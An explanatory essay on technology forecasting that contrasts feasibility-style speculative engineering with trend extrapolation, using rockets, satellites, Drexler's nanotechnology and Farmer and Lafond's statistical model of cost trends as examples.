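# Speculative Engineering and Trend Extrapolation in Technology Forecasting

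## Two ways to predict a technology

Technology forecasting is the attempt to predict what machines and methods people will have, and when. Forecasters commonly use two methods for a technology that does not yet exist. Speculative engineering, which many writers call exploratory engineering, uses known physical law and plausible designs to work out what people could build. Trend extrapolation predicts a quantity by continuing the pattern of its past values. The two methods rely on different evidence, and their results often seem to conflict.

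### When will something reach orbit?

Suppose a forecaster in the early 1950s wants to know when a satellite will first orbit the Earth. Engineers have already given one kind of answer. In 1946 Major General Curtis LeMay asked Project RAND, a research group inside the Douglas Aircraft Company, whether a satellite was feasible. He gave the group three weeks, according to RAND's catalogue page for the study. The result was Douglas Aircraft Company's *Preliminary Design of an Experimental World-Circling Spaceship* (1946).

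The engineers began with a requirement, the level a measured quantity must reach for a technology to work. For a satellite, it was a speed of about 17,000 miles an hour. They then calculated what speed rockets could reach from how fast the exhaust leaves the engine and how much of the starting weight is propellant. Their estimates of both relied on German experience with the V-2 missile. No single rocket burning either of the fuels they considered could reach the required speed, but a stack of rockets could if each stage dropped away once empty. A four-stage vehicle burning alcohol and liquid oxygen, weighing about 234,000 pounds at launch, would put 500 pounds into orbit. The project would take about five years. The engineers conceded that the craft would be "bulky, expensive, and inefficient" by later standards, and that its launch weight was the least certain figure in the study. They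 wrote that the most important point was that a satellite could be made at all with the methods of the day.

*How to Think a Science Fiction Story*, an excerpt from a 1961 essay by the rocket engineer and science fiction writer G. Harry Stine, describes a prediction made by extending a trend. By his account, members of the Air Force Office of Scientific Research drew a curve in 1953 of the highest speed that vehicles had reached at each date. They extended the curve, and it reached orbital velocity in late 1957. Stine's own version starts with a runner at 10 miles an hour and a horse at 30, followed by a train at 128 in 1905, aircraft at 500 in the late 1930s and the speed of sound in 1947.

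Sputnik went up on 4 October 1957. At the lowest point of its orbit, according to NASA, it moved at 18,000 miles an hour.

The curve gave a much more accurate date than the engineers did, if Stine remembered correctly. He told the story more than three years after Sputnik, so it is weaker evidence than a written forecast from 1953 would be. The engineers' five years, counted from 1946, would have ended in 1951. But they were estimating how long a project would take once a government decided to start one, and they couldn't predict the date of that decision from calculations about rockets.

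Informed opinion was less accurate than the trend curve. The editor's introduction to Stine's piece reports that *Look* magazine, pooling scientists' views at the start of 1958, expected no one in orbit until between 1970 and 1980. Stine guessed 1967, but Yuri Gagarin reached orbit in April 1961. A Hudson Institute text on forecasting claims that journalists and social commentators using simple extrapolations have in many cases predicted the future better than very skilled scientists and engineers.

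Stine's speed curve also implied that crewed vehicles would reach "near-infinite speeds by 1982". His other curves implied that each person would control energy equal to the Sun's output by 1981, and that anyone born after 2000 would live forever, barring accidents. In the mailing-list post *PREDICTION*, Sullivan (1996) cited these forecasts as a lesson in naive extrapolation. Relativity rules out near-infinite speeds, and a physicist could have said so in 1961 without any data on vehicles.

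### "Can it exist?" and "how much, by when?"

The usual description of speculative engineering comes from K. Eric Drexler, the engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology. In a passage quoted in Robin Hanson's *My Critique Of Drexler*, he says it studies "the timeless implications of known physical law" rather than the time-bound consequences of what people do. The work resembles the first, conceptual phase of ordinary design. But according to LessWrong's entry *Exploratory engineering* (2010), an ordinary design leads to an object, while an exploratory one leads to an understanding of what some future manufacturing process could make. A review of Drexler on the Fourmilab site distinguishes what people have already done, what physics forbids, and what people could do if they worked out how and could pay for it. A feasibility analysis, a single piece of speculative engineering, tries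 to show that a technology belongs in the third category.

Such an analysis does not predict when a technology will arrive. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky used an equation for rocket motion to show that liquid fuels could drive a rocket fast enough for space travel. The first rocket reached space 41 years later, a delay that no one could have calculated from his equation. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) counts Tsiolkovsky's work as a success for the method and argues for more work of this kind. Epoch AI also acknowledges that it picked its examples to make the point and that the method's record might look far worse if all the failures were listed. It says the method shows a plausible path to a technology given enough resources, "rather than saying when exactly it'll exist".

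Trend extrapolation supplies dates, but it needs a series of past values to extend. The number of artificial satellites was zero in every year before 1957, so forecasters could not extend that series to predict the first launch. They had to find a related quantity that was already changing, and speed was a good choice. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* similarly argues that extrapolation is often the more reliable guide for tasks that AI systems already perform with at least minimal competence, but is much less reliable for tasks they cannot perform at all.

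Extrapolation also requires knowing what level the trend must reach for the event to happen. In *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that a line that has been steady for many years will often stay steady for another year or two. They object that forecasters usually want to know what point on the line corresponds to an event that matters. The Air Force officers could read a date for orbit off their curve because they already knew the required speed from mechanics, so even their apparently pure extrapolation relied on physics.

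Many apparent conflicts between the two approaches arise because they address different questions. An engineer who said in 1946 that a satellite was feasible did not contradict an analyst who said that none would fly before 1957. The approaches can really conflict when a trend runs past a physical limit, as Stine's did, or when an engineer gives a design a date that implies progress far faster than any on record. They can also conflict when someone argues that a trend has to stop because nobody can name the invention that would continue it. Stine admitted that his curve did not show how the next gain in speed would come, and much of the argument between the two camps is about whether that omission should count against a curve.

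### Exponentials and S-curves

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. The time it takes to double, called its doubling time, is then constant. If the quantity starts at N₀ and has a doubling time of T years, its value after t years is N₀ × 2^(t/T).

On ordinary graph paper, an exponential curve looks flat for a long time and then rises steeply. A logarithmic scale gives equal vertical distances to equal ratios, so the step from 1,000 to 2,000 is as tall as the step from 16,000 to 32,000. On this scale, an exponential is a straight line whose slope shows the doubling time. Forecasters extend this line to predict future values.

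An S-curve, or sigmoid, looks exponential at first, slows after an inflection point and levels off at a ceiling. An epidemic is the standard example: infections multiply until most people have caught the disease and few remain to catch it. The most common formula for an S-curve with ceiling K is K / (1 + (K/N₀ − 1) × 2^(−t/T)). The table compares a quantity that grows without limit with one that has a ceiling of 100,000. Both start at 1,000 with an initial doubling time of two years.

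| Year | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 4,000 | 3,900 |
| 6 | 8,000 | 7,500 |
| 10 | 32,000 | 24,400 |
| 14 | 128,000 | 56,400 |
| 20 | 1,024,000 | 91,200 |

After six years the two curves differ by less than a tenth, which ordinary measurement error could easily hide. After twenty they differ by a factor of eleven. The inflection point comes a little after year 13, when the S-curve passes half its ceiling. The early data alone are not enough to predict the slowdown, but a forecaster who knows the ceiling can predict it from the start, because the headroom, the factor by which the quantity can still improve, is only 100.

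Stine's speed curve bent upward even on a logarithmic scale, so its doubling time was shrinking. If the first doubling takes 16 years, the next 8, the next 4 and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into 32 years. A smooth curve through real data can therefore reach infinity on a particular date, such as 1982.

He also noticed that each kind of vehicle on the curve improved quickly and levelled off near its practical limit, and then a vehicle built on a new principle took over. A long trend can therefore be a series of S-curves, and it lasts as long as people keep developing new kinds of technology. Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) describes how the airspeed record climbed through three or four generations of engine and then stayed at about 3,500 kilometres an hour, because nobody had the economic or regulatory will to build the next generation.

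### The Gods of Straight Lines

Alexander, a blogger who often writes about science and forecasting, gave trend extrapolation its best-known slogan in *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018). He had attended a conference about a paper by the economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, which found that steady progress in many fields had required ever more researchers. Transistor density, for example, kept growing at about 35 percent a year, but eighteen times as many people were working on it as in 1971. Most of the audience saw this as a problem that better institutions could fix.

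Alexander thought that constant growth from exponentially increasing inputs should be the null hypothesis, the assumption to keep until strong evidence overturns it. He argued that if economic growth had risen in proportion to the number of researchers, the 25-fold increase in researchers since 1930 would have turned growth of 2 percent a year into 50 percent. Life expectancy at age 65 was rising by two years per decade in 1930. If that rate had risen in proportion to the number of biomedical researchers, it would have reached ten years per decade by about 1955, and nobody would have needed to die of old age since then. Marathon records have also improved at a steady or falling rate, although far more people now compete.

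Other participants suggested that a few geniuses do all the real work, or that universities have become worse at supporting research. Neither explanation covers sport or ancient Greece, so Alexander preferred a third, that people make the easy discoveries first. For example, one man made the first modern discovery of an element, phosphorus, in the 1670s by examining his own urine, while discovering element 117 required a chain of laboratories in two countries.

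Somebody then objected that science must soon stagnate, since the number of researchers cannot grow exponentially forever. Alexander jokingly answered that the Gods of Straight Lines are stronger than the Gods of the Copybook Headings, meaning that the trend beats common sense. In Rudyard Kipling's poem, the Gods of the Copybook Headings stand for the commonsense maxims that schoolchildren copied out for handwriting practice. A futurist in 1970 would have found a million transistors on a chip absurd, and ten billion even more absurd, but chips have since passed both numbers.

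He accepted that trends can change. Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, seemed to him to be slowing already, and he named the Dark Ages and the Industrial Revolution as breaks in nearly every long series. He claimed only that arguments of the form "that exponential can't possibly continue" have a very bad record, and he offered no mechanism to explain why. He wrote that he did not understand these trends and found them creepy, but would not want to bet against them.

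The evidence is weaker than the slogan suggests, because Alexander gave striking cases rather than a count of how often such arguments have failed, and one of the cases is evidence against his argument. He imagines a forecaster in ancient Greece who extrapolates the growth of the world economy and correctly predicts a fifty-thousandfold increase over two thousand years, which implies one doubling about every 128 years. But if the Industrial Revolution raised the growth rate, as he says, then earlier growth was slower than that average, and the forecaster's extrapolation would have fallen far short. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay objected that it mixes very different things. In the commenter's view, packing transistors onto a chip is engineering with a clear measure of success, where smoothly diminishing returns are unsurprising, whereas someone like Newton reaches a result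 that others' work has only just put within one person's reach. Another commenter pointed out that large groups are hard to coordinate. This would also explain why more researchers have not brought faster progress, and institutions might be able to reduce the problem.

Alexander is less fatalistic in the 2026 essay. He writes that the best way to predict how long a trend will last is to understand the process that generates it. Forecasters should fall back on Lindy's law, the rule that a process will on average continue for about as long as it already has, only when they are truly ignorant. Under the distribution he assumes, a trend that has lasted t years has a t/(t + s) chance of lasting at least s more. A seven-year-old AI trend therefore has a 1 − 7/9, or 22 percent, chance of changing within two years.

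### Inside and outside views

Understanding the process and falling back on a rule of thumb correspond to the inside and outside views, an older distinction in psychology that the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Inside vs. outside view* traces to a 1993 paper by Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo. An inside view is a prediction based on the details of the case, and an outside view is one based on how similar cases turned out. A team writing a school curriculum can estimate its finishing date from the chapters left to write or from how long other teams took.

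People often classify speculative engineering as the inside view and trend extrapolation as the outside view. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo listed trend extrapolation among the many different things he had heard people call the outside view, along with the stricter practice of counting how often an event occurred in similar situations. He wanted people to stop using the phrase and say which method they meant.

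Speculative engineering and trend extrapolation do not correspond to the inside and outside views. The RAND engineers reasoned from how rockets work, but they took their starting values from the V-2, a rocket that had already been built. And anyone who reads a feasibility analysis can take the outside view by asking how often earlier ones came true.

To extrapolate, a forecaster must first choose which data series to extend. According to Stine, the speed of aircraft was already levelling off in the early 1950s, so a forecaster who extended that series alone would not have predicted a satellite. The Air Force curve kept climbing because its makers plotted missiles and aeroplanes on the same graph. They did so because of a causal belief that a new kind of vehicle takes over when an old one reaches its limit.

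Alexander's exchange at the conference has the same structure. The person who predicted stagnation extrapolated the number of researchers, which at its present rate of growth must eventually reach the size of the human population. Alexander extrapolated the output of research instead. The two trends cannot both continue unless something besides additional people starts to do research. Alexander saw this, and mentioned a survey in which AI researchers expected machines to begin doing science in about thirty years. That is a claim about how research works and what might replace human researchers, and he could not have chosen which trend to extend by extrapolation alone.

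## Working out whether a technology can be built

An engineer doing a feasibility analysis can ignore two constraints of product design, keeping the cost down and using the tools at hand, and concentrate on making the argument hard to refute. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) describes the goal as a lower bound on what a future technology could do. For example, if a crude design would reach orbit, later engineers should be able to do at least that.

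### The procedure

The work goes roughly in this order:

1. Specify the device and the performance it must reach. Nobody can test "a spacecraft" against physics, but the RAND engineers could test a vehicle that puts 500 pounds into orbit.
2. List the physical laws that limit the device. Only established laws count, because a design that needs a new discovery is a guess about science.
3. Choose a design that is easy to analyse, even where a better one probably exists. Simple shapes and familiar materials behave in ways that an engineer can calculate.
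4. Add safety margins. Assume weaker materials, heavier parts and larger losses than seem likely, and see whether the device still works.
5. Check each component, and check that the components work together.
6. State what remains unshown, such as how to manufacture the parts or who would pay for them.

The procedure deliberately uses a cautious design, because if that design works on paper, better ones should work too. Its failure shows much less, since a better design might still succeed.

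*Nanosystems*, Drexler's 1992 textbook on machines made of molecules, covers scaling laws, molecular motion, errors and damage, and energy loss before it turns to parts and systems. Works in Progress' *Nanotechnology's spring* (2022) describes several design rules that follow from the physics. An aluminium beam five atoms thick would be too floppy to use, so designers choose diamond. Electrons can jump between wires up to three nanometres (billionths of a metre) apart, so the wires need to be farther apart than that. A cosmic ray can ruin a machine by displacing a single atom, so the machine needs spare parts or a way to repair itself.

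One motor in Drexler's book turns 48 billion times a minute. This is more plausible than it sounds. The stress in a spinning hoop depends on its density and rim speed, not its radius, so a hoop a million times smaller can turn a million times as fast under the same stress.

### Tsiolkovsky's rocket

Tsiolkovsky's analysis of 1903 is the classic success. A rocket gains speed by throwing propellant backwards. Each kilogram of propellant adds more speed than the one before, because the rocket has become lighter and the same push moves less mass. Adding up all these small gains produces the rocket equation:

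change in speed = exhaust speed × ln(initial mass / final mass)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, the initial mass is the mass of the fully fuelled rocket, and the final mass is its mass once the propellant is gone. The mass ratio is the initial mass divided by the final mass.

A rocket needs a change in speed of about 9.4 kilometres a second to reach a low orbit, including what it loses to gravity and air resistance on the way up. Hydrogen burning in oxygen leaves the engine at about 4.4 kilometres a second. The ratio of the rocket's launch mass to its final mass must be e^(9.4/4.4), or about 8.5, so propellant makes up 88 percent of the launch weight. Such a rocket is difficult but imaginable. At an exhaust speed of 1 kilometre a second, roughly what gunpowder gives, the ratio is e^9.4, or about 12,000, so a 12-tonne rocket would deliver only about one kilogram to orbit, including its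 own casing.

Tsiolkovsky was right that liquid fuels could take a rocket to space. Epoch AI recounts that he also concluded that solid fuels such as gunpowder could not, which was true only of the solid fuels he knew. Chemists later made solid propellants with exhaust speeds above 2 kilometres a second, and rockets using only solid propellants have launched satellites.

The equation also shows how much a safety margin helps. With hydrogen and oxygen, 12 percent of the launch weight is left for tanks, engines and cargo. The table gives the cargo, as a share of launch weight, for different guesses at the weight of the tanks and engines. In the two-stage rocket, each stage supplies half the speed.

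| Tanks and engines, as a share of each full stage without its load | Cargo with one stage | Cargo with two stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.0% | 7.3% |
| 12% | none | 6.5% |
| 20% | none | 3.2% |

A forecaster who relied on the one-stage design would be wrong if the tanks came out slightly too heavy. The two-stage design still works if its tanks weigh twice as much as expected, so it is a much better basis for claiming that people can reach orbit.

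Tsiolkovsky's calculation showed that chemical fuels could provide enough speed and which ones engineers should try. Engineers still had to work out how to pump liquid hydrogen, keep the engine from melting, steer the vehicle and find funding. According to Drexler on Futurismic, physicists of the early twentieth century understood rocket propulsion well but lacked the engineering expertise and metalworking to build large aerospace vehicles.

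### Clarke's relay

In 1945 the writer Arthur C. Clarke proposed using three satellites to relay radio, television and telephone signals around the world. The time a satellite takes to circle the Earth depends only on the size of its orbit. For a circular orbit of radius r and period T, r³ = GMT²/4π², where G is the gravitational constant and M is the Earth's mass. A period of one day gives a radius of about 42,000 kilometres, which is about 36,000 kilometres above the ground. A satellite at that height over the equator keeps pace with the Earth's rotation, so it appears stationary from the ground. It is in line of sight of about 163 degrees of longitude along the equator, so covering everything except the polar regions takes three satellites.

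Epoch AI estimates that Clarke was about 19 years ahead of the technology. He was wrong about how people would build and run the satellites. He described space stations with live-in crews, supplied regularly by rocket. Radio equipment in 1945 used vacuum tubes, which burn out and need replacing. By the time engineers launched relay satellites, they had transistors, and the satellites worked with nobody aboard. Clarke's main result still held because the geometry of the orbit does not depend on whether the satellite has a crew.

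### Drexler's molecular machines

Molecular nanotechnology is harder to judge than rockets and relays, which already exist. Drexler proposed machines that would build products by placing atoms or small molecules one at a time, under computer control. The central device was the assembler, a molecular machine that would hold reactive molecules in position and make them bond where the designer wanted. Assemblers could also build more assemblers, so production could grow quickly and cheaply.

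According to Works in Progress, Drexler described a route to this technology in a 1981 paper. Engineers would first design proteins that act as machine parts, then use them to build tougher machines that work without water. His main evidence came from biology. The ribosome, which makes proteins in every living cell, already builds to instructions, adding about two amino acids a second in humans. "Molecular machines in the cell demonstrate that molecular machines work", he wrote in *Engines of Creation*, his popular 1986 book.

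Many scientists were unconvinced by Drexler. Chemistry World's *Viewing a bacterial flagellar motor in atomic detail* reports that some accused him of ignoring basic chemistry by supposing that people could arrange atoms into arbitrary structures. Drexler had not gone that far. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes him as saying that assemblers "will not be able to build everything that could exist". But his popular book encouraged large expectations. In *Bridging the Gaps*, López (2004) argued that the book used science fiction's storytelling methods to bridge the gap between what chemists could do and what Drexler promised, so that assemblers seemed inevitable. This criticism doesn't refute the engineering, but it is a fair warning that a technology can seem inevitable when a writer moves quickly past the steps nobody has demonstrated.

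The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, a family of carbon molecules. He made two objections, both of which he considered fundamental. The first was that a machine would have to control many atoms at once to control a reaction, and its fingers, themselves made of atoms, would be too fat to fit. The second was that the fingers would be too sticky. *Molecular assemblers* (2020) quotes him as saying that the atoms of the machine's hands "will adhere to the atom that is being moved", and he argued that the machine often could not release its load in the right place.

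The two men debated this in *Nanotechnology*, a 2003 cover story in C&EN, the American Chemical Society's magazine. Drexler answered that he had never proposed a separate finger for every atom. Each of his tools would carry a reactive group bonded to it, and the tool's shape and restricted motion would determine which reaction took place. Enzymes control reactions in a similar way, but they work in water, and much of the dispute was about whether machines could have the same control without water.

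In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed Drexler's idea of molecular manufacturing in *A Matter of Size*. It accepted that people could calculate the performance of such systems in theory, but found that nobody could reliably predict what error rates, speeds and efficiencies they would reach, or which line of research would lead to them. It recommended funding researchers who could connect the models to experiments. This was reasonable at the time, because Drexler had checked many components on paper but nobody had tested the most important one, the chemistry, in a laboratory.

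### What people have built since

Researchers have since made a good deal of molecular machinery, mostly by other methods. In *The slow road to digital matter*, published on Soft Machines, the physicist Richard Jones cites the work of Ben Feringa, who won a Nobel Prize in 2016 for molecular motors, and Ned Seeman, who founded the field of building chosen shapes out of DNA. Both approaches borrow from living cells, where heat jostles the molecules, water resists every movement and parts assemble themselves. Jones suspects Drexler took the wrong lesson from biology when he tried to apply mechanical engineering to chemistry.

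The statistician Cosma Shalizi came to a similar view in a July 2026 update to his page *Nanotechnology* (1995). He writes that even people whom Drexler inspired ended up with projects that were more chemical than mechanical, though he still regards *Engines of Creation* as a model of serious speculation. Works in Progress compares the situation to flight. Birds proved that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but aeroplanes work on different principles and are far more capable than machines that flap their wings. Living cells likewise prove that some molecular machines work in water, but they are weaker evidence that rigid machines would work in a vacuum.

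The most direct test of Smalley's objections came in 2025 and 2026 from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa. Its researchers practise mechanosynthesis, making chemical bonds by mechanically moving molecules into position. They adapted the scanning tunnelling microscope, which maps individual atoms by measuring the current between a surface and a very fine tip. Somewhereville's *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2026) shows a flat silicon chip moving above a silicon surface dotted with tall molecules, each of which serves as both the microscope's tip and a chemical tool.

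To place carbon, the researchers remove a protective iodine atom from one of these molecules and line the molecule up with a chosen spot on the chip. They switch off the voltage and bring the two surfaces together in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre until a bond forms. Then they pull the surfaces apart and use another molecule to inspect the result.

The first experiments removed single hydrogen atoms and succeeded in 27 of 28 trials, according to Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) then reported placing pairs of carbon atoms at sites they had prepared. They succeeded in 184 of 197 attempts, arranged nine pairs in an X, and extended some pairs into chains of four atoms.

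Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, used the same molecular tool on bare silicon. It left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, and it often pulled a silicon atom out of the surface instead. They then redesigned the tool to remove silicon atoms deliberately, replacing one of its germanium atoms with carbon and shortening its legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts.

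Smalley's "sticky fingers" problem appears in these results as an error rate that varies with the tool and the surface. This is strong evidence against his claim that the problem is fundamental, because one counterexample refutes a claim of impossibility. It is much weaker evidence for Drexler's whole system, which needs every part to work. Biostasis, a cryonics publication with an interest in molecular repair, also says that the experiments do not amount to an assembler. The work comes from one company's researchers, and the co-authors include Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who have promoted this approach for more than two decades. Other laboratories still need to repeat the experiments.

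The experiments are also still very far from a useful machine. They take place in a vacuum, at either −269 °C or −196 °C, and handle one site at a time. Cowie and colleagues made two neighbouring four-carbon chains in four transfers, with success rates of 93, 97, 92 and 84 percent, which gives a 70 percent chance of completing all four without an error. At 93 percent a step, the chance of a hundred faultless steps is less than one in a thousand. Even 163 successes out of 163 are compatible with a true failure rate of about 2 percent. A useful machine would have to find and correct its mistakes, and Blue and colleagues have begun to do this by removing stray silicon atoms that an earlier step had left behind.

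Speed is another obstacle. At Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, an AI system arranged 37 carbon monoxide molecules into a honeycomb on a copper surface. Techno-Science's *Esta IA constrói um material, molécula por molécula* reports that this took about 900 operations and more than 25 hours, and that each move took about a minute. The system moved whole molecules and did not bond them into a new material. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, so placing one a minute would take roughly 10¹⁷ years. Nobody has built one of Drexler's assemblers, and his plan avoids this problem only if they can build enormous numbers of other assemblers.

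### From possible to soon

*Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* reports that in 1986 Drexler predicted assemblers within 30 years, and that the futurist Ray Kurzweil expected full molecular nanotechnology around 2025. Neither date came from the feasibility analysis, and both have passed.

In *My Critique Of Drexler*, the economist Hanson objects that Drexler argues with great care that advanced nanotechnology is possible, then assumes with almost no argument that it will arrive suddenly. Hanson calls Drexler one of his heroes and thinks little in *Nanosystems* is likely to be very wrong. Drexler's physics would be equally consistent with technology growing at its present rate for a few more centuries before reaching physical limits, or growing ten times more slowly for millennia. A finished nanotechnology could make things very quickly, but people could still take a long time to develop it.

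Hanson guessed that people had covered 10 to 30 percent of the way in the 27 years since Drexler's first book, with no noticeable acceleration, and so had one to three centuries to go. At a constant pace, his figures give 63 to 243 years. His alternative date is much weaker than his objection to Drexler's timing, mainly because he had no measured series behind the percentage. He asked experts for better estimates.

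A reader replied under the post that a century or two sounded right if humans did the work, but that it would be reasonable to expect faster progress with capable machine researchers. How much they would help depends on why progress has been slow. Jones considers three explanations in *The slow road to digital matter*. Many supporters of Drexler believe that a conservative scientific establishment diverted the money to ordinary materials science. Jones doubts this, because American scientists could not have stopped laboratories in China from doing the work if it were easy. The other possible explanations are that Drexler's followers underestimated the practical difficulties, or that the mechanical approach was wrong from the start. Jones thinks AI might speed up progress if politics had been the only obstacle, but he sees no clear reason to expect it to make a mistaken design work.

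Laboratory work limits the gain as well. Suppose a century of work remains, and a fifth of it is experimental time that machines cannot shorten. Researchers who did everything else ten times as fast would finish in 28 years, not ten. The Oak Ridge system chose its own moves, but each still took a minute, and people sometimes had to repair the microscope's tip. The reader's reply is a good reason to doubt Hanson's assumption of a steady pace, but setting a new date would require estimating how much experimental work remains. This is why Epoch AI wants feasibility studies with explicit assumptions about AI.

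### Many routes or one

Critics of a future technology often find a fatal flaw in one design and conclude that nobody will reach the goal. In *Technology Forecasting*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen explains why this is a mistake. A critic of the Wright brothers could have been right that their methods would never reproduce the flight of a bird, but wrong to conclude that people could not fly. The Manhattan Project simultaneously pursued several ways of producing material for a bomb. Each faced severe obstacles, but the project needed only one to work.

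Having several ways to do each step can greatly raise the chance that a technology can be built. Suppose a technology needs five steps, each with a 70 percent chance of success. If the steps are independent, the chance that all five succeed is 0.7⁵, or 17 percent. If engineers instead have three independent methods for every step, each with a 70 percent chance, the chance that at least one method works for a given step is 1 − 0.3³, or 97 percent. The chance that all five steps succeed then rises to 87 percent.

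But if one of the five steps has only a single method, with a 20 percent chance of working, the chance that all five work drops to 18 percent, and extra methods for the other four steps cannot raise it above 20. Gwern's example is iterated embryo selection, which would breed many generations of human cells in a laboratory, choosing the best genomes each time. It needs a reliable way to turn stem cells into eggs and sperm and back again, and there is probably only one effective procedure. Scientists could instead synthesise a whole genome from scratch, for which several competing methods exist. Embryo selection had a head start, but Gwern bet on synthesis because researchers who get stuck with one method can switch to another.

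Alternatives also help less when they share a weakness. If the laws of thermodynamics rule out a goal, every route to it fails, and Gwern accepts arguments of that kind. Smalley's objections to nanotechnology applied best to a hand with separate fingers, and tools that hold their load by a chemical bond were an alternative. But every route to Drexler's factories has to keep errors rare and run vast numbers of operations at once. A sceptic has a better case arguing from those requirements than attacking a particular tool.

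Famous examples alone cannot show how often feasibility analyses are right, because people mostly remember the successes. Tsiolkovsky and Clarke are famous because engineers eventually built what they described. In an essay on California's technological enthusiasts, the historian Patrick McCray (2012) describes the excitement that began in the 1970s over space colonies, nanotechnology and life extension. No one has built a space colony, but it is hard to count the idea as a failure, because a feasibility analysis sets no deadline and an unbuilt colony may be impossible or merely too expensive. Building the machine would settle the question, but until then a mistaken analysis can go undetected for centuries.

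## Extending a measured trend

Forecasters can use old records to test trend extrapolation without waiting centuries for the outcome. They hide the later years of a record, extend the trend from the earlier years and compare the result with what happened. This method, called hindcasting, has given extrapolation a measured error rate, which speculative engineering still lacks.

### Fitting the line

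The forecaster should choose the metric before plotting anything. Suppose one series in ten looks straight by chance. Someone who plots twenty unrelated series has an 88 percent chance of finding at least one straight line, and would learn nothing from it about the future.

A good metric also measures the same thing throughout the record. A kilowatt-hour of electricity, for example, is the same amount of energy in every decade. But the price of a television set understates the progress, because the sets themselves have improved enormously.

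According to Farmer and Lafond's *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), the price of one watt of solar panel capacity fell from $256 in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 dollars) to $0.82 in 2013.

The forecast also depends on how far back the trend starts. Farmer and Lafond estimate the slope as the average yearly change in the natural logarithm of the price. The years in between cancel out, so this equals the last logarithm minus the first, divided by the number of years. From 1956 to 2013 the slope is (ln 0.82 − ln 1,910)/57, or −0.136. Since 1980 it has been about −0.10. Extending the first slope to 2030 gives a price of 8 cents a watt, and extending the second gives 15 cents.

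A long window includes years when the industry was very different, such as 1958, when solar cells were first put to practical use, on a satellite. But a short window makes the slope less certain. If a price varies from its trend as much as solar prices have, ten years of data fix the slope only to within about five percentage points a year. A forecaster who sees the line steepen halfway through a twenty-year record may therefore be looking at noise. In *Straight lines on graphs*, the blogger joelbkr makes the same point about the length of task that AI models can complete, for which he counts only about twenty effective data points. When Farmer and Lafond tried windows of different lengths on many technologies, the errors kept shrinking up to 16 years, the longest they reported in detail. The sensible default is to use the whole record unless something other than the shape of the curve suggests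 that the early years belong to a different process.

The forecaster must also decide where the extended line begins. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) fitted a line through all past costs of solar electricity. Recent costs were above the line, so the forecast cost dropped sharply in the first year. Farmer and Lafond started from the latest value instead and found this more accurate on average, especially for the first few years of a forecast. When a cost departs from its trend, the forecaster shouldn't expect it to return.

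Finally, the forecaster attaches an error range and lists what has to stay constant. For solar panels, the list might include growing sales and no lasting shortage of materials. *The Population Bomb*, a 1968 book by the biologist Paul Ehrlich, shows why the list is useful. Ehrlich extended the trend in world population and predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. The LessWrong essay *Generalizing from One Trend* points out that the population grew even more than he expected, but so did the food supply. His forecast depended on food production falling behind, and he could have checked that against the trend in food production. The essay's other example is *Dow 36,000*, a 1999 book that predicted a huge rise in share prices shortly before a crash. One commenter thought the prediction was reasonable but that being confident of it was a mistake.

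### How the error grows

Farmer and Lafond's method treats the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

log cost next year = log cost this year + μ + shock

The drift μ is the slope of the trend and is negative when the cost is falling. The shock is a random number with mean zero and standard deviation K. Shocks are permanent, so a year in which the cost is higher than expected raises the forecast for every later year.

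A forecast made τ years ahead can go wrong for two reasons. New shocks will arrive, and since each adds K² to the variance, together they add K²τ. The forecaster has also estimated the slope from only m yearly changes. That estimate has a variance of K²/m, and a mistake in the slope grows in proportion to the number of years, which adds K²τ²/m. The total is

variance = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The two parts are equal when τ = m, so if a forecast extends further ahead than the data go back, a wrong slope adds more error than new shocks do.

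For solar panels, K is 0.15. With twenty years of data and a forecast ten years ahead, the variance is 0.0225 × (10 + 100/20), or 0.34, and the standard deviation is 0.58. Because the forecast is for the logarithm of cost, one standard deviation is a factor of e^0.58, or about 1.8. If the logarithm has been falling by 0.10 a year, a product that costs a dollar today should cost 37 cents in ten years, with a one-standard-deviation range of 21 to 66 cents.

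Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on the costs of technologies ranging from transistors and DNA sequencing to polyester and beer. They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They forecast costs up to 20 years ahead from every possible year in each record, using only the previous five yearly changes to estimate the slope. This produced 6,391 forecasts.

The errors grew with time roughly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large. The formula assumes that one year's shock is unrelated to the next, whereas in the real data good years tended to follow good years. Farmer and Lafond therefore added a term that carries part of each shock into the following year. Carrying over 63 percent matched the errors well for forecasts of nearly every length. In the example above, this raises one standard deviation from a factor of 1.8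 to 2.2.

The table applies the corrected formula to the same product, which costs a dollar today.

| Years ahead | Forecast cost | Range of one standard deviation | Chance that the cost has risen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 cents | 78 cents to $1.06 | 26% |
| 5 | 61 cents | 37 to 99 cents | 15% |
| 10 | 37 cents | 17 to 80 cents | 10% |
| 20 | 14 cents | 4 to 49 cents | 6% |

As a forecaster extends a falling price trend further into the future, the exact price becomes harder to predict but a lower price becomes more likely, because the trend eventually outweighs the noise. Farmer and Lafond forecast roughly a 5 percent chance that solar panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

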